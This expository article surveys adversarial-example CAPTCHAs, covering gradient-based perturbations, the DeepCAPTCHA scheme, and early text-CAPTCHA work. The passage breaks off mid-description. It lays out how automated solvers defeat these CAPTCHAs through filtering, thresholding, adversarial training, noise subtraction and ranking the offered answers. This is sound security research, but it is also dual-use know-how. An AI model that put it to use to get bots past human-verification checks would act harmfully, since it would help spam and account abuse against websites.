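# Adversarial-example CAPTCHAs and how solvers adapted to them

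## CAPTCHAs, neural solvers and adversarial examples

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell human visitors from automated programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and the classic version asks the visitor to type a string of distorted letters. An adversarial-example CAPTCHA alters the image with changes computed to make a neural network misread it while people still read it correctly. Researchers first proposed this in 2016, when ordinary distortion no longer kept machine-learning programs from solving CAPTCHAs.

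### What a CAPTCHA has to do

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current computer programs cannot. One of its examples of automated abuse is a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own universities, and each school received over 21,000 votes while every other school received fewer than 1,000. The same problem is more serious when programs open thousands of free email accounts a minute or try passwords one after another.

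A challenge is a single puzzle served to a visitor. The CAPTCHA maker generates and serves challenges, and the solver is the program that answers them automatically. The solver's success rate is the share of challenges it answers correctly.

Formally, an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA is a test on which at least a share α of people have a success rate above β, and any program with a success rate above η would yield a solution to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. Under this definition, the solver's operator knows everything about how the test works except the random choices behind each challenge, so a scheme that depends on a secret database or secret code does not qualify.

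Von Ahn and colleagues also show that repetition can widen any gap between people and programs. If people pass a challenge 90% of the time and a solver passes it 10% of the time, requiring at least two correct answers out of three raises people's pass rate to about 97% and lowers the solver's to about 3%. The extra challenges test visitors' patience, and they don't help the site if programs do as well as people.

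Researchers have not agreed on how often a solver may succeed before a CAPTCHA counts as broken. In *reCAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008) mention a convention of at most one success in 10,000 tries, because a program that downloads 10,000 images makes its internet address look suspicious. They count a CAPTCHA as broken at 5%. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) thought one in 10,000 too ambitious, since random guesses can succeed, and set the limit at 1%, measured on at least 1,000 challenges that the solver has not seen. In *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017) found limits from 0.6% to around 5% in the literature and chose 1.5% for DeepCAPTCHA, their image scheme built on adversarial examples. A scheme that a solver passes 3% of the time is therefore secure by one paper's limit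 and broken by another's, so the success rate is more informative than the verdict. The right limit also depends on what the site protects, since, as Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues observed in *CAPTCHAs*, an advertisement posted in a blog may do less harm than a hacked email account.

Osadchy and colleagues ask that people pass a CAPTCHA more than 75% of the time, in an average of at most 15 seconds. This is fairly lenient, since reCAPTCHA users succeeded in 96.1% of more than a billion responses when the task was to type two words from scanned books.

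These limits apply to whole challenges, so a perturbation on text can work even if the solver still reads many single characters correctly. If a challenge has six characters and errors on them are independent, a solver that reads half of all characters correctly passes only 1.6% of challenges. People need about 95% per character to reach 75% overall. On a challenge that asks for one picture, the perturbation has to make the solver answer wrongly 98.5% of the time to meet the 1.5% limit.

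### How solvers had weakened CAPTCHAs by 2016

A text solver must split the string into characters and recognise each one. Chellapilla and Simard (2004), in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, found that most schemes of the time tested only recognition, and machine learning broke these easily. The harder schemes also made the splitting difficult. Seven years later, Bursztein and colleagues ran a single tool against 15 schemes from popular websites and broke 13 of them, by their standard of a 1% success rate. On five schemes, the tool solved at least half of the challenges. Once it had separated the characters, simple classifiers could recognise them well enough without neural networks.

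A CAPTCHA maker could respond with heavier distortion, but that also makes the text harder for people to read. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation*, describe an experiment that Google reported in 2014, in which people and an AI system read the same, most heavily distorted texts. People got 33% right and the AI system got 99.8% right, although a CAPTCHA depends on people doing better than machines.

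Image CAPTCHAs were also soon broken. The image version of Google's reCAPTCHA showed visitors a sample picture and asked them to select similar ones from nine candidates. *I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) describes a solver that sent the pictures to image-annotation services and Google's own reverse image search, then selected the candidates whose descriptive tags matched. It solved 70.78% of the reCAPTCHA challenges, at 19 seconds each, and 83.5% of the challenges in a similar scheme at Facebook. It still solved 41.57% of the reCAPTCHA challenges when it ran on ordinary hardware without any online services. Solvers then were far weaker than today's, but these success rates were already many times above the loosest limit in the literature.

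What CAPTCHA makers needed was a change to the image that costs a program much more than it costs a person.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and computed changes, hardly visible to people, that made the network misclassify them. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the computed change is called an adversarial perturbation. In one set, made for the image-recognition network AlexNet, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich.

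Write x for the image, as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, f for the classifier, and l for the wrong label that the perturbation should produce. The task is to find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary length of r. In words: of all valid images that the network labels l, find the one closest to x. For a neural network this is too hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues moved the condition on the label into the quantity to minimise:

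c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is small when the network is confident in the wrong label l. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized, and the attacker searches over c for the smallest change that still produces that label.

The direction of an adversarial perturbation matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the answers were still correct.

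Solving an optimisation problem for every image is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with one step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, y the correct label, θ the network's learned parameters, and J the loss that training minimizes. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each value, so every pixel moves up or down by ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. Computing the whole perturbation takes one backward pass through the network. The basic method pushes the network's answer away from the correct label but does not control which wrong label results.

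A linear classifier with four pixels is enough to see the mechanism. Let its weights be w = (2, −1, 3, −2), and let it answer "A" when the score w·x is positive and "B" when the score is negative. The image x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5) has the score

1.0 − 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.3

so the answer is A. To do the most damage with ε = 0.05, lower the pixels that have positive weights and raise the pixels that have negative ones. The result is (0.45, 0.65, 0.25, 0.55), with the score

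0.9 − 0.65 + 0.75 − 1.1 = −0.1

and the answer is now B. The score fell by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4. There are sixteen ways of moving each of the four pixels up or down by 0.05, and this is the only one that takes the score below zero.

More pixels make the effect much stronger, because the shift in the score is ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. If 10,000 pixels all have weights of size 2 and each changes by one grey level out of 255, the score moves by about 78 when every change goes in the harmful direction, but typically by less than 1 when the directions are random. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel in the harmful direction to attack a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the altered digits easily.

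From this, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave largely linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and cast doubt on it. An image and its perturbed version did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the path between them crossed more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. The four-pixel calculation is therefore exact for linear classifiers but only an intuition for deep networks. The method still works on both. At ε = 0.25, one of the deep networks in Goodfellow and colleagues' tests misclassified 89.4% of perturbed digits.

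### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Every method needs some limit on how much it may alter the image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sorts the known techniques by three measures of this change. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel, which ε limits in the fast gradient sign method. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the length ‖r‖₂ in the problem of Szegedy and colleagues. L0 is the number of pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes.

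The smallest change that turns the four-pixel A into a B depends on how change is measured. Under L∞, it moves all four pixels by slightly more than 0.0375. Under L2, it changes the pixels in proportion to their weights, with a total length just over 0.07. Under L0, one pixel is enough. Lowering the third, which has the largest weight, by a little more than 0.1 turns the A into a B. On a real image, a small L∞ limit tends to produce a faint haze over the whole picture, while a small L0 limit tends to produce a few conspicuous dots. All three measures only roughly approximate what a person notices.

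### Fooling a network one cannot see

Computing the gradient in these formulas requires the network's architecture and parameters. Someone who has them works in the white-box setting, and someone who doesn't works in the black-box setting. A CAPTCHA maker normally works in the black-box setting, because the solver runs on somebody else's computer.

Transfer offers a way round this, because a perturbation computed on one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third network, built like the first, on the second half. Then they computed the smallest perturbations that fooled the first network every time, and tested the other two networks on the perturbed digits.

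| Images shown | Error of the second network (same data, different layers) | Error of the third network (different data, same layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbations, average size about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

A perturbation just large enough to fool one network transfers poorly to others, but a somewhat larger one transfers much better, which gives a CAPTCHA maker a reason to use more than the minimum. Transfer is still unreliable, since an error rate of 43% means the third network classifies 57% of the digits correctly.

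To exploit transfer, the maker needs a substitute model on which to compute the perturbation. The substitute is a solver that the maker trains or downloads and has white-box access to. The perturbation protects the site only to the extent that real solvers make the same mistakes as the substitute.

The best-known countermeasure on the side of the network is adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture of two costs:

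α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

With α = 0.5, the clean image and its perturbed version count equally, and the procedure computes new perturbations against the current network throughout training. The error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had little effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the test.

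In the same experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues also computed perturbations on the original network and tested the adversarially trained network on the perturbed digits. Its error rate was 19.6%. This test is closer to CAPTCHAs, with the original network as the maker's substitute model and the trained network as a solver that reads about 80% of the perturbed digits. However, the experiment covered only small images of digits and one way of making perturbations, and Osadchy and colleagues point out that it was still possible to construct new adversarial examples against networks trained this way.

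### The reversal of roles

In most research on adversarial examples, an attacker computes the perturbation to get past a spam filter or a face-recognition system, and the owner of the network defends against it. Xu and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs reverse these roles. The website protects itself by computing what the literature calls an attack, and the bot has to be robust to it. Solver operators can therefore use published defences, such as adversarial training.

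The standard of success also changes. A spammer profits from any message that gets past the filter, whereas a CAPTCHA maker has to fool the solver nearly every time. An error rate of 89.4% is alarming for the owner of a network. But if a CAPTCHA showed a single digit, a solver with that error rate would still succeed 10.6% of the time, enough for the scheme to count as broken by every limit in use.

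The maker of an adversarial CAPTCHA has some advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. Xu and colleagues cite the argument that the perturbation only has to be tolerable to people, not invisible, and that larger perturbations are easier to find and harder to remove. The challenge also has to resist solvers only for the short period in which the visitor may answer. Von Ahn and colleagues observed of CAPTCHAs in general that a better solver next year does not affect a decision the site made today.

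Their definition is less favorable to the maker on secrecy. If the solver's operator may know everything except the random choices, the operator may know how the maker computes its perturbations and which substitute model it uses. The operator also works on the image after the maker can no longer change it.

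## 2016–2017: DeepCAPTCHA and noise built to survive filtering

The simplest thing a solver's operator can do with a challenge is filter the image before passing it to the network. Osadchy and colleagues designed DeepCAPTCHA, first described in March 2016, to withstand such filtering. Their tests showed that the perturbations known at the time didn't survive simple filters well enough for a CAPTCHA, so they designed a new kind that did. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis independently suggested using adversarial images in CAPTCHAs the same year, but only as a general idea.

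### What simple filters do to a perturbation

An input transformation is a fixed operation applied to an image before recognition, such as thresholding or median filtering. Thresholding turns pixels brighter than a cutoff white and all others black. A 5×5 median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the 25 pixels in the square around it, which removes fine speckle and leaves larger shapes mostly intact.

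Osadchy and colleagues perturbed 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "Shetland sheepdog" and "cellular telephone". They used the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues and the fast gradient sign method. On the digits, a threshold at the middle of the brightness range cancelled 95% of the perturbations from optimisation and 97.6% of those from the fast gradient sign method.

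Thresholding removes this noise because MNIST digits are white on black. With ε = 0.25, the value in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, a black pixel rises from 0 to at most 64 on a scale of 255, and a white pixel falls from 255 to no lower than 191. A cut-off at 128 returns both to their original values. To survive, the perturbation would have to move some pixels by more than half the brightness range, which people would notice. Thresholding also requires no knowledge of how the maker computed the perturbation.

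Photographs have no such cut-off, and the median filter worked best on them. The table gives the results for photographs, including those for the method that Osadchy and colleagues designed next.

| Perturbation | Average time per photograph | Fooled the network | True label restored by the median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 120.94 s | 85.2% | 16.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.33 s | 97.8% | 60.81% |
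| Immutable adversarial noise | 1.01 s | 100% | 0% |

The fast gradient sign method is quick enough for a website but loses most of its effect to a filter that any image editor includes. Optimisation holds up better, but two minutes per image is far too slow, and a solver that reads 16.2% of the filtered images is still about ten times over the 1.5% limit. (The 60.81% is also higher than the 55.2% of clean photographs that the same network read correctly in a later test. The filter test probably started from photographs that the network could already read.)

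Osadchy and colleagues say the filter works because the perturbation is small, depends little on the underlying image, and looks much the same everywhere. In an evenly coloured patch, the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel up or down by the same ε, so the median of 25 pixels is also shifted by ε, in whichever direction most of them moved. The filter therefore leaves the perturbation in such a patch as large as before, but replaces the pixel-by-pixel pattern that caused the misclassification with blotches of pixels shifted in the same direction.

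Osadchy and colleagues concluded that black-and-white images are a poor basis for adversarial CAPTCHAs and turned to photographs. *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019) likewise states that their noise cannot be used to generate text CAPTCHAs.

### How immutable adversarial noise works

The DeepCAPTCHA paper uses the term "immutable adversarial noise" for a perturbation that withstands attempts to remove it. The noise should fool the network at least 98.5% of the time, resist removal by any efficient means, leave the image easy for people to recognise, and be fast enough to compute for a service that may need millions of challenges per second.

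DeepCAPTCHA started from the fast gradient sign method because it was fast. The method was weak against filters, and it also gave no control over which wrong label the network output. The network often assigned a close relative of the right label, such as "cellular telephone" for a hand-held computer, which gave away much of the answer. Ozbulak, Van Messem and Pintor (2021) later found in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* that 71% of the adversarial examples that transferred from one model to another ended up in one of the five classes the model had ranked highest for the clean image.

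The new method therefore picks a decoy class at random and pushes the image towards it. In the notation of the fast gradient sign method, with d for the decoy class, the procedure is:

1. Start with a small step size, ε = 5.
2. Update the image by x ← x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, d)), and repeat until the network answers d with a confidence of at least 0.8.
3. Apply the 5×5 median filter to a copy of the result and let the network classify the copy.
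4. If the network recovers the true class, increase ε by 5 and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The minus sign is there because each step lowers the loss for the decoy, whereas the original method raises the loss for the correct label. The larger ε in later rounds makes the perturbation coarser and stronger, and the repeated gradients tie it more closely to the particular image. Both make it harder to filter out. (The printed pseudocode would get stuck in the fourth step, since the image already satisfies the condition for leaving the second. The description in the text makes clear that the targeted steps run again with the larger ε.)

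In an example from Osadchy and colleagues, the network classifies the original image as a Shetland sheepdog with a confidence of 0.67. After the perturbation, the label changes to "tandem bicycle" with a confidence of 0.98, and after the median filter, to "chainlink fence" at only 0.15. A person still sees a sheepdog, with some visible noise.

The method fooled the network on all 1,000 photographs. The median filter restored none of them, but that result was guaranteed because the procedure runs until that filter fails. The speed is less convincing, since at one image per second, producing a million challenges per second would take about a million graphics cards like the one in the experiment, although a CAPTCHA maker can compute challenges in advance. *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Litman and Hajaj, 2026), which refines the method, adds that a random decoy may require many steps on some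 modern networks and that people often notice the noise.

The procedure stops as soon as the network's top answer for the filtered image is wrong, so the true class may still be in second place.

### Twelve pictures and two challenges

A DeepCAPTCHA challenge shows the perturbed photograph above a set of smaller, clean pictures, and the visitor clicks on the one that shows the same kind of object. Osadchy and colleagues preferred clicking to typing because objects often have several names and typed answers would need a version for every language. The other small pictures show classes drawn at random, never including the decoy.

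The photograph should come fresh from the web or social media, and the maker discards it after use. An operator who had the original could compare it with the altered version to find the perturbation, or simply classify the original. The operator may know everything else: the network and its parameters, the algorithm, and the fixed picture that represents each class.

A random guess among twelve pictures succeeds 8.3% of the time, which is above every limit in the literature. The site therefore has to give users more than one challenge, and whether they will tolerate that depends on how accurately and quickly they solve each one.

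Osadchy and colleagues recruited 472 people through Microworkers, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person solved ten challenges, in a version with 8, 12, 16 or 20 pictures to choose from. The first two columns below are their results. The other columns square the success rates and double the time.

| Pictures | People's success rate | Average time | Guesser passes two | People pass two | Average time for two |
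|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.18% | 6.04 s | 1.56% | 79.5% | 12.1 s |
| 12 | 86.67% | 7.66 s | 0.69% | 75.1% | 15.3 s |
| 16 | 79.98% | 8.36 s | 0.39% | 64.0% | 16.7 s |
| 20 | 74.37% | 9.66 s | 0.25% | 55.3% | 19.3 s |

Osadchy and colleagues recommend two challenges with twelve pictures each. A guesser passes (1/12)² = 0.69% of the time, and people pass 0.8667² = 75.1% of the time, just above the required 75%. The average time is 15.3 seconds, slightly over their limit of 15 seconds, although the median is 10.4. With eight pictures, people do clearly better on both pass rate and time, but a guesser passes 1.56% of the time, just over the 1.5% limit. They note this and prioritize security. The difference matters little, because limits in the literature vary so widely.

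The data somewhat overstate how well real visitors would do. Before computing these figures, Osadchy and colleagues removed 182 of the 4,720 answers: those that took more than 45 seconds, and all answers from people who averaged more than 40 seconds or got at most one in ten right. If the removals were spread evenly across the four versions, the 75% for two challenges holds only if about 85% of the removed answers were right, which is unlikely given how they were chosen. On the other hand, squaring the pass rate for one challenge assumes that the two results are independent. Someone who passes the first challenge is probably better than average at the second, which would raise the share of people who pass both.

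### Filters and other networks

For the main security test, Osadchy and colleagues made 1,000 perturbed photographs against a network called CNN-F and tried seven filters on them, each with a wide range of settings. The best setting of each restored the true label in the following shares of images:

| Filter | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Median | 0% |
| Averaging | 0% |
| Circular averaging | 0.1% |
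| Gaussian low-pass | 0.1% |
| Laplacian | 0.2% |
| Wavelet denoising | 0.2% |
| Non-local means | 0.3% |

This is good evidence that a perturbation built to survive one filter also survives others, since the procedure never used the other six. However, all seven filters are fixed formulas, and none was trained on examples of clean photographs.

Osadchy and colleagues next tested transfer by giving the same images to three other networks and a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

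| Solver | Success rate on perturbed photographs | Success rate on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-F (the maker's own network) | 0% | 55.2% |
| AlexNet | 0% | 55.6% |
| CNN-M | 0.1% | 58.7% |
| CNN-S | 0.1% | 60.5% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.5% | 23.99% |

The transfer here is strikingly complete compared with Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with digits, where error rates ranged from 43% to 98%. But these solvers were weak even for their time. CNN-F comes from *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) and closely resembles AlexNet, from 2012. All the networks in the test were trained on the same photographs, and each misclassified about four in ten clean images or more. Much better networks already existed. A year before the first version of DeepCAPTCHA, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported six combined networks that had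 the right class among their top five answers for all but 4.94% of ImageNet photographs. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) lists single-network accuracies of 73.48% for VGG-16 and 76.13% for ResNet-50 when only the top answer counts.

The table therefore doesn't show how well the perturbation transfers to a stronger solver with a different design. Any clean-up could also have achieved only limited accuracy, since these networks would still have failed on about 40% of perfectly restored photographs.

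The weak network is also a problem for the CAPTCHA's maker. In the full scheme, photographs come from the web without labels, and the maker treats its own network's label as the correct answer whenever the network's confidence is high enough. If that label is wrong, a person who recognises the object fails the challenge.

### Training on the perturbed images

An operator who keeps failing can turn to adversarial training, which Osadchy and colleagues simulated in five rounds. In each round, they computed 2,000 new perturbed images against the current network, added them to a pool, and continued training the network on a mix of clean and perturbed images.

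The resulting networks averaged 7.7% success on held-out perturbed images from earlier rounds, and the best reached 13%, but all of them failed on every newly computed image. Osadchy and colleagues then combined the networks from the different rounds into a committee that summed their scores and chose the class with the highest total. The committee correctly classified 1.1% of the newest images, still below the limit.

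The 7.7% deserves more attention than the 100% failure rate, because the experiment computed each new perturbation from the gradient of the same network it was meant to fool. A real CAPTCHA maker would have to use a retrained substitute model, and Osadchy and colleagues did not test whether perturbations transfer between two separately retrained networks. The images from earlier rounds are closer to what an operator would face if the maker did nothing.

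On those images, retraining already breaks the recommended scheme by the scheme's own limit. A solver can choose the picture that matches the network's label, if one of the twelve does, and otherwise guess at random. With a network that labels 7.7% of images correctly, it passes one challenge in about 0.077 + 0.923/12 = 15.4% of cases and two challenges in 2.4%. With the best network, it passes two challenges in 4.1% of cases. The training also used few images. The whole pool of perturbed images was 10,000, or ten per class, while Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 1,281,167 training photographs.

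Osadchy and colleagues reply that the maker has the advantage in such a contest. To retrain, the operator needs perturbed images with correct labels, and would have to pay people to label them because the existing network misreads them. The maker already knows every label, so it can imitate the retraining at lower cost and then compute new perturbations against the retrained network.

The point about labels is weaker than it looks. DeepCAPTCHA assumes that the solver's operator has full knowledge of the network and the algorithm. Such an operator can run the algorithm on labelled ImageNet photographs, as the paper's own experiment did, and generate as many labelled training images as computing time allows. Human solving services could also label real challenges cheaply. The maker's ability to retrain is a more serious advantage, but its value depends on how closely the retrained network resembles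 a solver that the maker cannot see.

### Subtracting a similar perturbation

Osadchy and colleagues' most original test is an attack they call noise approximation. The perturbation that makes a classifier mistake one image of a lion for a rooster may resemble the perturbation that does the same for another lion. If so, an attacker can compute a set of perturbations in advance and subtract each from the challenge image until one works.

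In their example, the operator has 1,200 photographs of each class and computes a perturbation to move each photograph to each of the 999 other classes, for a total of 1,198,800 perturbations per class. At the speed of their experiment, a single graphics card would take about two weeks for one class and 38 years for all thousand, though the work is easy to divide among many cards.

The operator first runs the network on the challenge to find the decoy class, say "rooster". For each of the twelve pictures, the operator then subtracts from the challenge, one at a time, the 1,200 stored perturbations that lead from that picture's class to "rooster", and runs the network on each result, which takes up to 14,400 attempts per challenge.

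The attack succeeded on 3 of 1,200 challenges (0.25%) when lions were perturbed into roosters, and on all 200 test images when handwritten 1s were perturbed into 2s. In 90% of the handwritten cases, the first stored perturbation was enough. Handwritten 1s look much alike, but photographs of lions differ in pose, background and lighting, all of which affect the perturbation. Osadchy and colleagues infer that CAPTCHA makers should use only natural photographs from classes with moderate or high variety. This is reasonable, but it rests on a single pair of photographic classes. A thousand classes probably include some whose photographs are much more alike than those of lions, and an operator could concentrate on these.

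### A solver that looks only at the twelve answers

In the tests with filters and other networks, no solver succeeded more than 0.5% of the time. A visitor to the site chooses among twelve options, so random guessing would succeed 8.3% of the time. The solvers did so much worse than chance because Osadchy and colleagues counted a success only when the network's first choice among all 1,000 classes was correct.

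A solver can do the same. The pictures for the answers are fixed, so its operator can work out their classes once and store them. For each challenge, the solver picks the highest of the network's 1,000 scores that belongs to one of the twelve answers on offer. The decoy class that the perturbation was designed to produce has by far the highest score overall, but the scheme never offers it as an answer, so the solver cannot choose it. The solver therefore succeeds if the true class outscores eleven classes drawn at random. None of the tests in the paper measured whether it does.

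Suppose that the perturbation has pushed the true class of a sheepdog photograph down to tenth place among the 999 classes other than the decoy. It fails only if one of the nine classes above it happens to be among the eleven wrong answers. The same calculation for other ranks gives:

| Rank of the true class, leaving out the decoy | Solver passes one challenge | Solver passes two |
|---|---|---|
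| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 57% | 33% |
| 100 | 31% | 10% |
| 170 | 13% | 1.7% |

To keep this solver below the 1.5% limit, the perturbation would have to push the true class below roughly 170th place in a typical challenge. A solver breaks the two-challenge scheme once it picks the right picture 12.3% of the time, only four percentage points better than guessing.

Nothing in the procedure specifically pushes the true class down that far. The usual training loss is J = −log p_d, where p_d is the network's probability for the decoy. The derivative of J with respect to the score of any other class k is p_k, the probability of that class. Lowering J therefore pushes the true class down hard at first, when its probability is high. By the time its probability has fallen from 0.67 to 0.01, the push is 67 times weaker, and nothing requires the true class to end up below any of the eleven random classes.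 This accounts only for the direct effect on the scores. Changing pixels affects many classes at once, so where the true class ends up has to be measured.

Osadchy and colleagues measure the distance between the sheepdog and the network's answer in "class positions in the score vector", but these distances are just differences between ImageNet class numbers. They report a distance of 214 from the sheepdog to the tandem bicycle, and 259 from the sheepdog to the chainlink fence after filtering. In the ImageNet list at Hugging Face, the sheepdog is class 230, the tandem bicycle 444 and the chainlink fence 489. Osadchy and colleagues take the larger distance as a sign that filtering moved the answer further from the truth, but the distances don't show how highly the network ranked the sheepdog.

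Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues later ran a similar test on other data in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022). They perturbed photographs of 365 kinds of scene towards randomly chosen classes, much as DeepCAPTCHA does. The network ranked the true class first in only 0.1% to 0.2% of cases, but placed it among the top five in 7% to 9%. The decoy nearly always takes first place, so chance would put the true class in the other four places about 1% of the time. The network's scores therefore still hold some information about the right answer. How much a ranking solver could gain from this depends on how the true class is distributed below fifth place, which the experiment did not cover. DeepCAPTCHA's stronger perturbations may also push the true class lower.

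An operator can also train a second network to interpret the scores. Li, Xie and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to identify the true class from only ResNet-50's 1,000 class scores. Perturbations had reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, and the small network raised it to 72.39%. This probably overstates the danger to DeepCAPTCHA, because those perturbations pushed away from the true label, which may leave a trace of it in the scores, whereas DeepCAPTCHA's push towards a random decoy. Even so, an attack on DeepCAPTCHA needs only 12.3% accuracy.

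Osadchy and colleagues acknowledge that some highly non-linear models resist adversarial examples better than ordinary networks, but consider them no threat because nobody could train them to separate 1,000 classes. Knowing the candidates also weakens this argument, because a DeepCAPTCHA solver has to separate only twelve classes.

A CAPTCHA designer could make ranking harder by choosing wrong answers that the network scores highly for the perturbed image. Many of these would probably be similar to the true class, such as a collie when the answer is a Shetland sheepdog, and people would confuse them too. For some collections, Osadchy and colleagues instead suggest leaving out classes similar to the true one. That makes the challenge easier for people, but it also removes the wrong answers most likely to outscore the right one.

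## 2018–2019: Text CAPTCHAs, where simple clean-up removes the noise

Osadchy and colleagues abandoned black-and-white images after thresholding removed nearly all the perturbations on handwritten digits. Their method therefore excluded text CAPTCHAs, which were still the most common kind. Two groups tried to perturb text anyway and published their methods in January and April 2019.

### Why text is harder to protect than photographs

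People and programs can recognise a character from its shape alone. Chenghui Shi, Xiaogang Xu and colleagues point out in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* that the colours and background of a text challenge carry no information about the answer, so a solver can discard them. Thresholding, which papers on text recognition usually call binarisation, removes them. Thresholding a photograph of a sheepdog would remove the shading and texture that a network needs.

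Thresholding MNIST digits also barely reduces the solver's accuracy, according to *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) suggests that networks trained on these digits misread perturbed ones mainly because the training images contain little grey. If so, thresholding removes the main cause of the errors along with the noise.

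Text also has few classes, with 10 for digits or 36 for digits and capital letters, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet, so the maker has fewer wrong answers to push a character towards. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) adds that text has a low-dimensional feature space, which the maker must account for if perturbations are to transfer. Training data is also easy to produce, since a program can draw any number of correctly labelled strings.

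Text recognition is still vulnerable when the solver doesn't clean the image. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), small changes to printed text made optical character recognition (OCR) software read chosen words as their opposites. *Effect of Adversarial Examples on the Robustness of CAPTCHA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) applied two known kinds of perturbation to CAPTCHAs but ignored preprocessing and did not test whether people could still read the results. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) later showed that an attack can succeed even against software that thresholds its input, by flipping whole pixels between black and white.

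### Ordinary perturbations on handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues' system, aCAPTCHA, includes ten preprocessing methods (nine filters and thresholding) and nine solvers, five for text and four for photographs. For a first test, they joined MNIST digits into 10,000 four-digit challenges. LeNet, a small, old neural network trained on 50,000 clean challenges, solved 95.87% of the 10,000.

They then perturbed the challenges against LeNet itself, using four published methods. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, finds the pixel with the most influence on the answer, changes it, and repeats until the answer is wrong. The other three look for the smallest change that fools the network, measured by L2, L0 or L∞. All four reduced LeNet's success rate to 0%, but clean-up restored much of it:

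| Perturbation | No clean-up | Thresholding alone | Best filter alone | Best filter plus thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0% | 13.93% | 49.70% | 68.99% |
| L2 | 0% | 73.51% | 4.22% | 78.28% |
| L0 | 0% | 1.38% | 30.40% | 32.69% |
| L∞ | 0% | 83.30% | 56.79% | 94.15% |

L∞ perturbations change many pixels slightly, and thresholding undoes nearly all of that. With light smoothing first, LeNet does almost as well as on clean digits. L0 perturbations change few pixels by large amounts, so most of the changes survive thresholding, but a filter can remove the specks they leave. The best filter depends on the perturbation, but an operator can try all ten methods, running each filter with and without thresholding, and keep whichever works. Even against the most resistant perturbation, 32.69% of attempts then succeed.

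Shi and colleagues probably calculated these figures by measuring accuracy on single digits and raising it to the fourth power. In later tests with three runs of 1,000 challenges, they report success rates of 0.01%, although a single success in 3,000 would be 0.03%. A solver that reads 10% of digits correctly would pass 0.1⁴ = 0.01% of four-digit challenges. The 2021 journal version of *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* describes six-digit challenges but repeats the figures 95.87%, 28.24% and 94.15% from the four-digit test. With the same accuracy per digit, they should have fallen to about 93.9%, 15.0% and 91.4%.

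### Perturbing frequencies instead of pixels

Shi and colleagues responded by changing the image's frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that give the rough shape of a digit to fine ones that give its edges. For an image of N × N pixels,

x[m, n] = (1/N²) · Σ X[u, v] · e^(2πi(um + vn)/N)

where x[m, n] is the pixel in row m and column n. The coefficient X[u, v] gives the strength of the wave that completes u cycles down the image and v cycles across it, and the sum runs over all u and v. The frequency version of JSMA works as follows:

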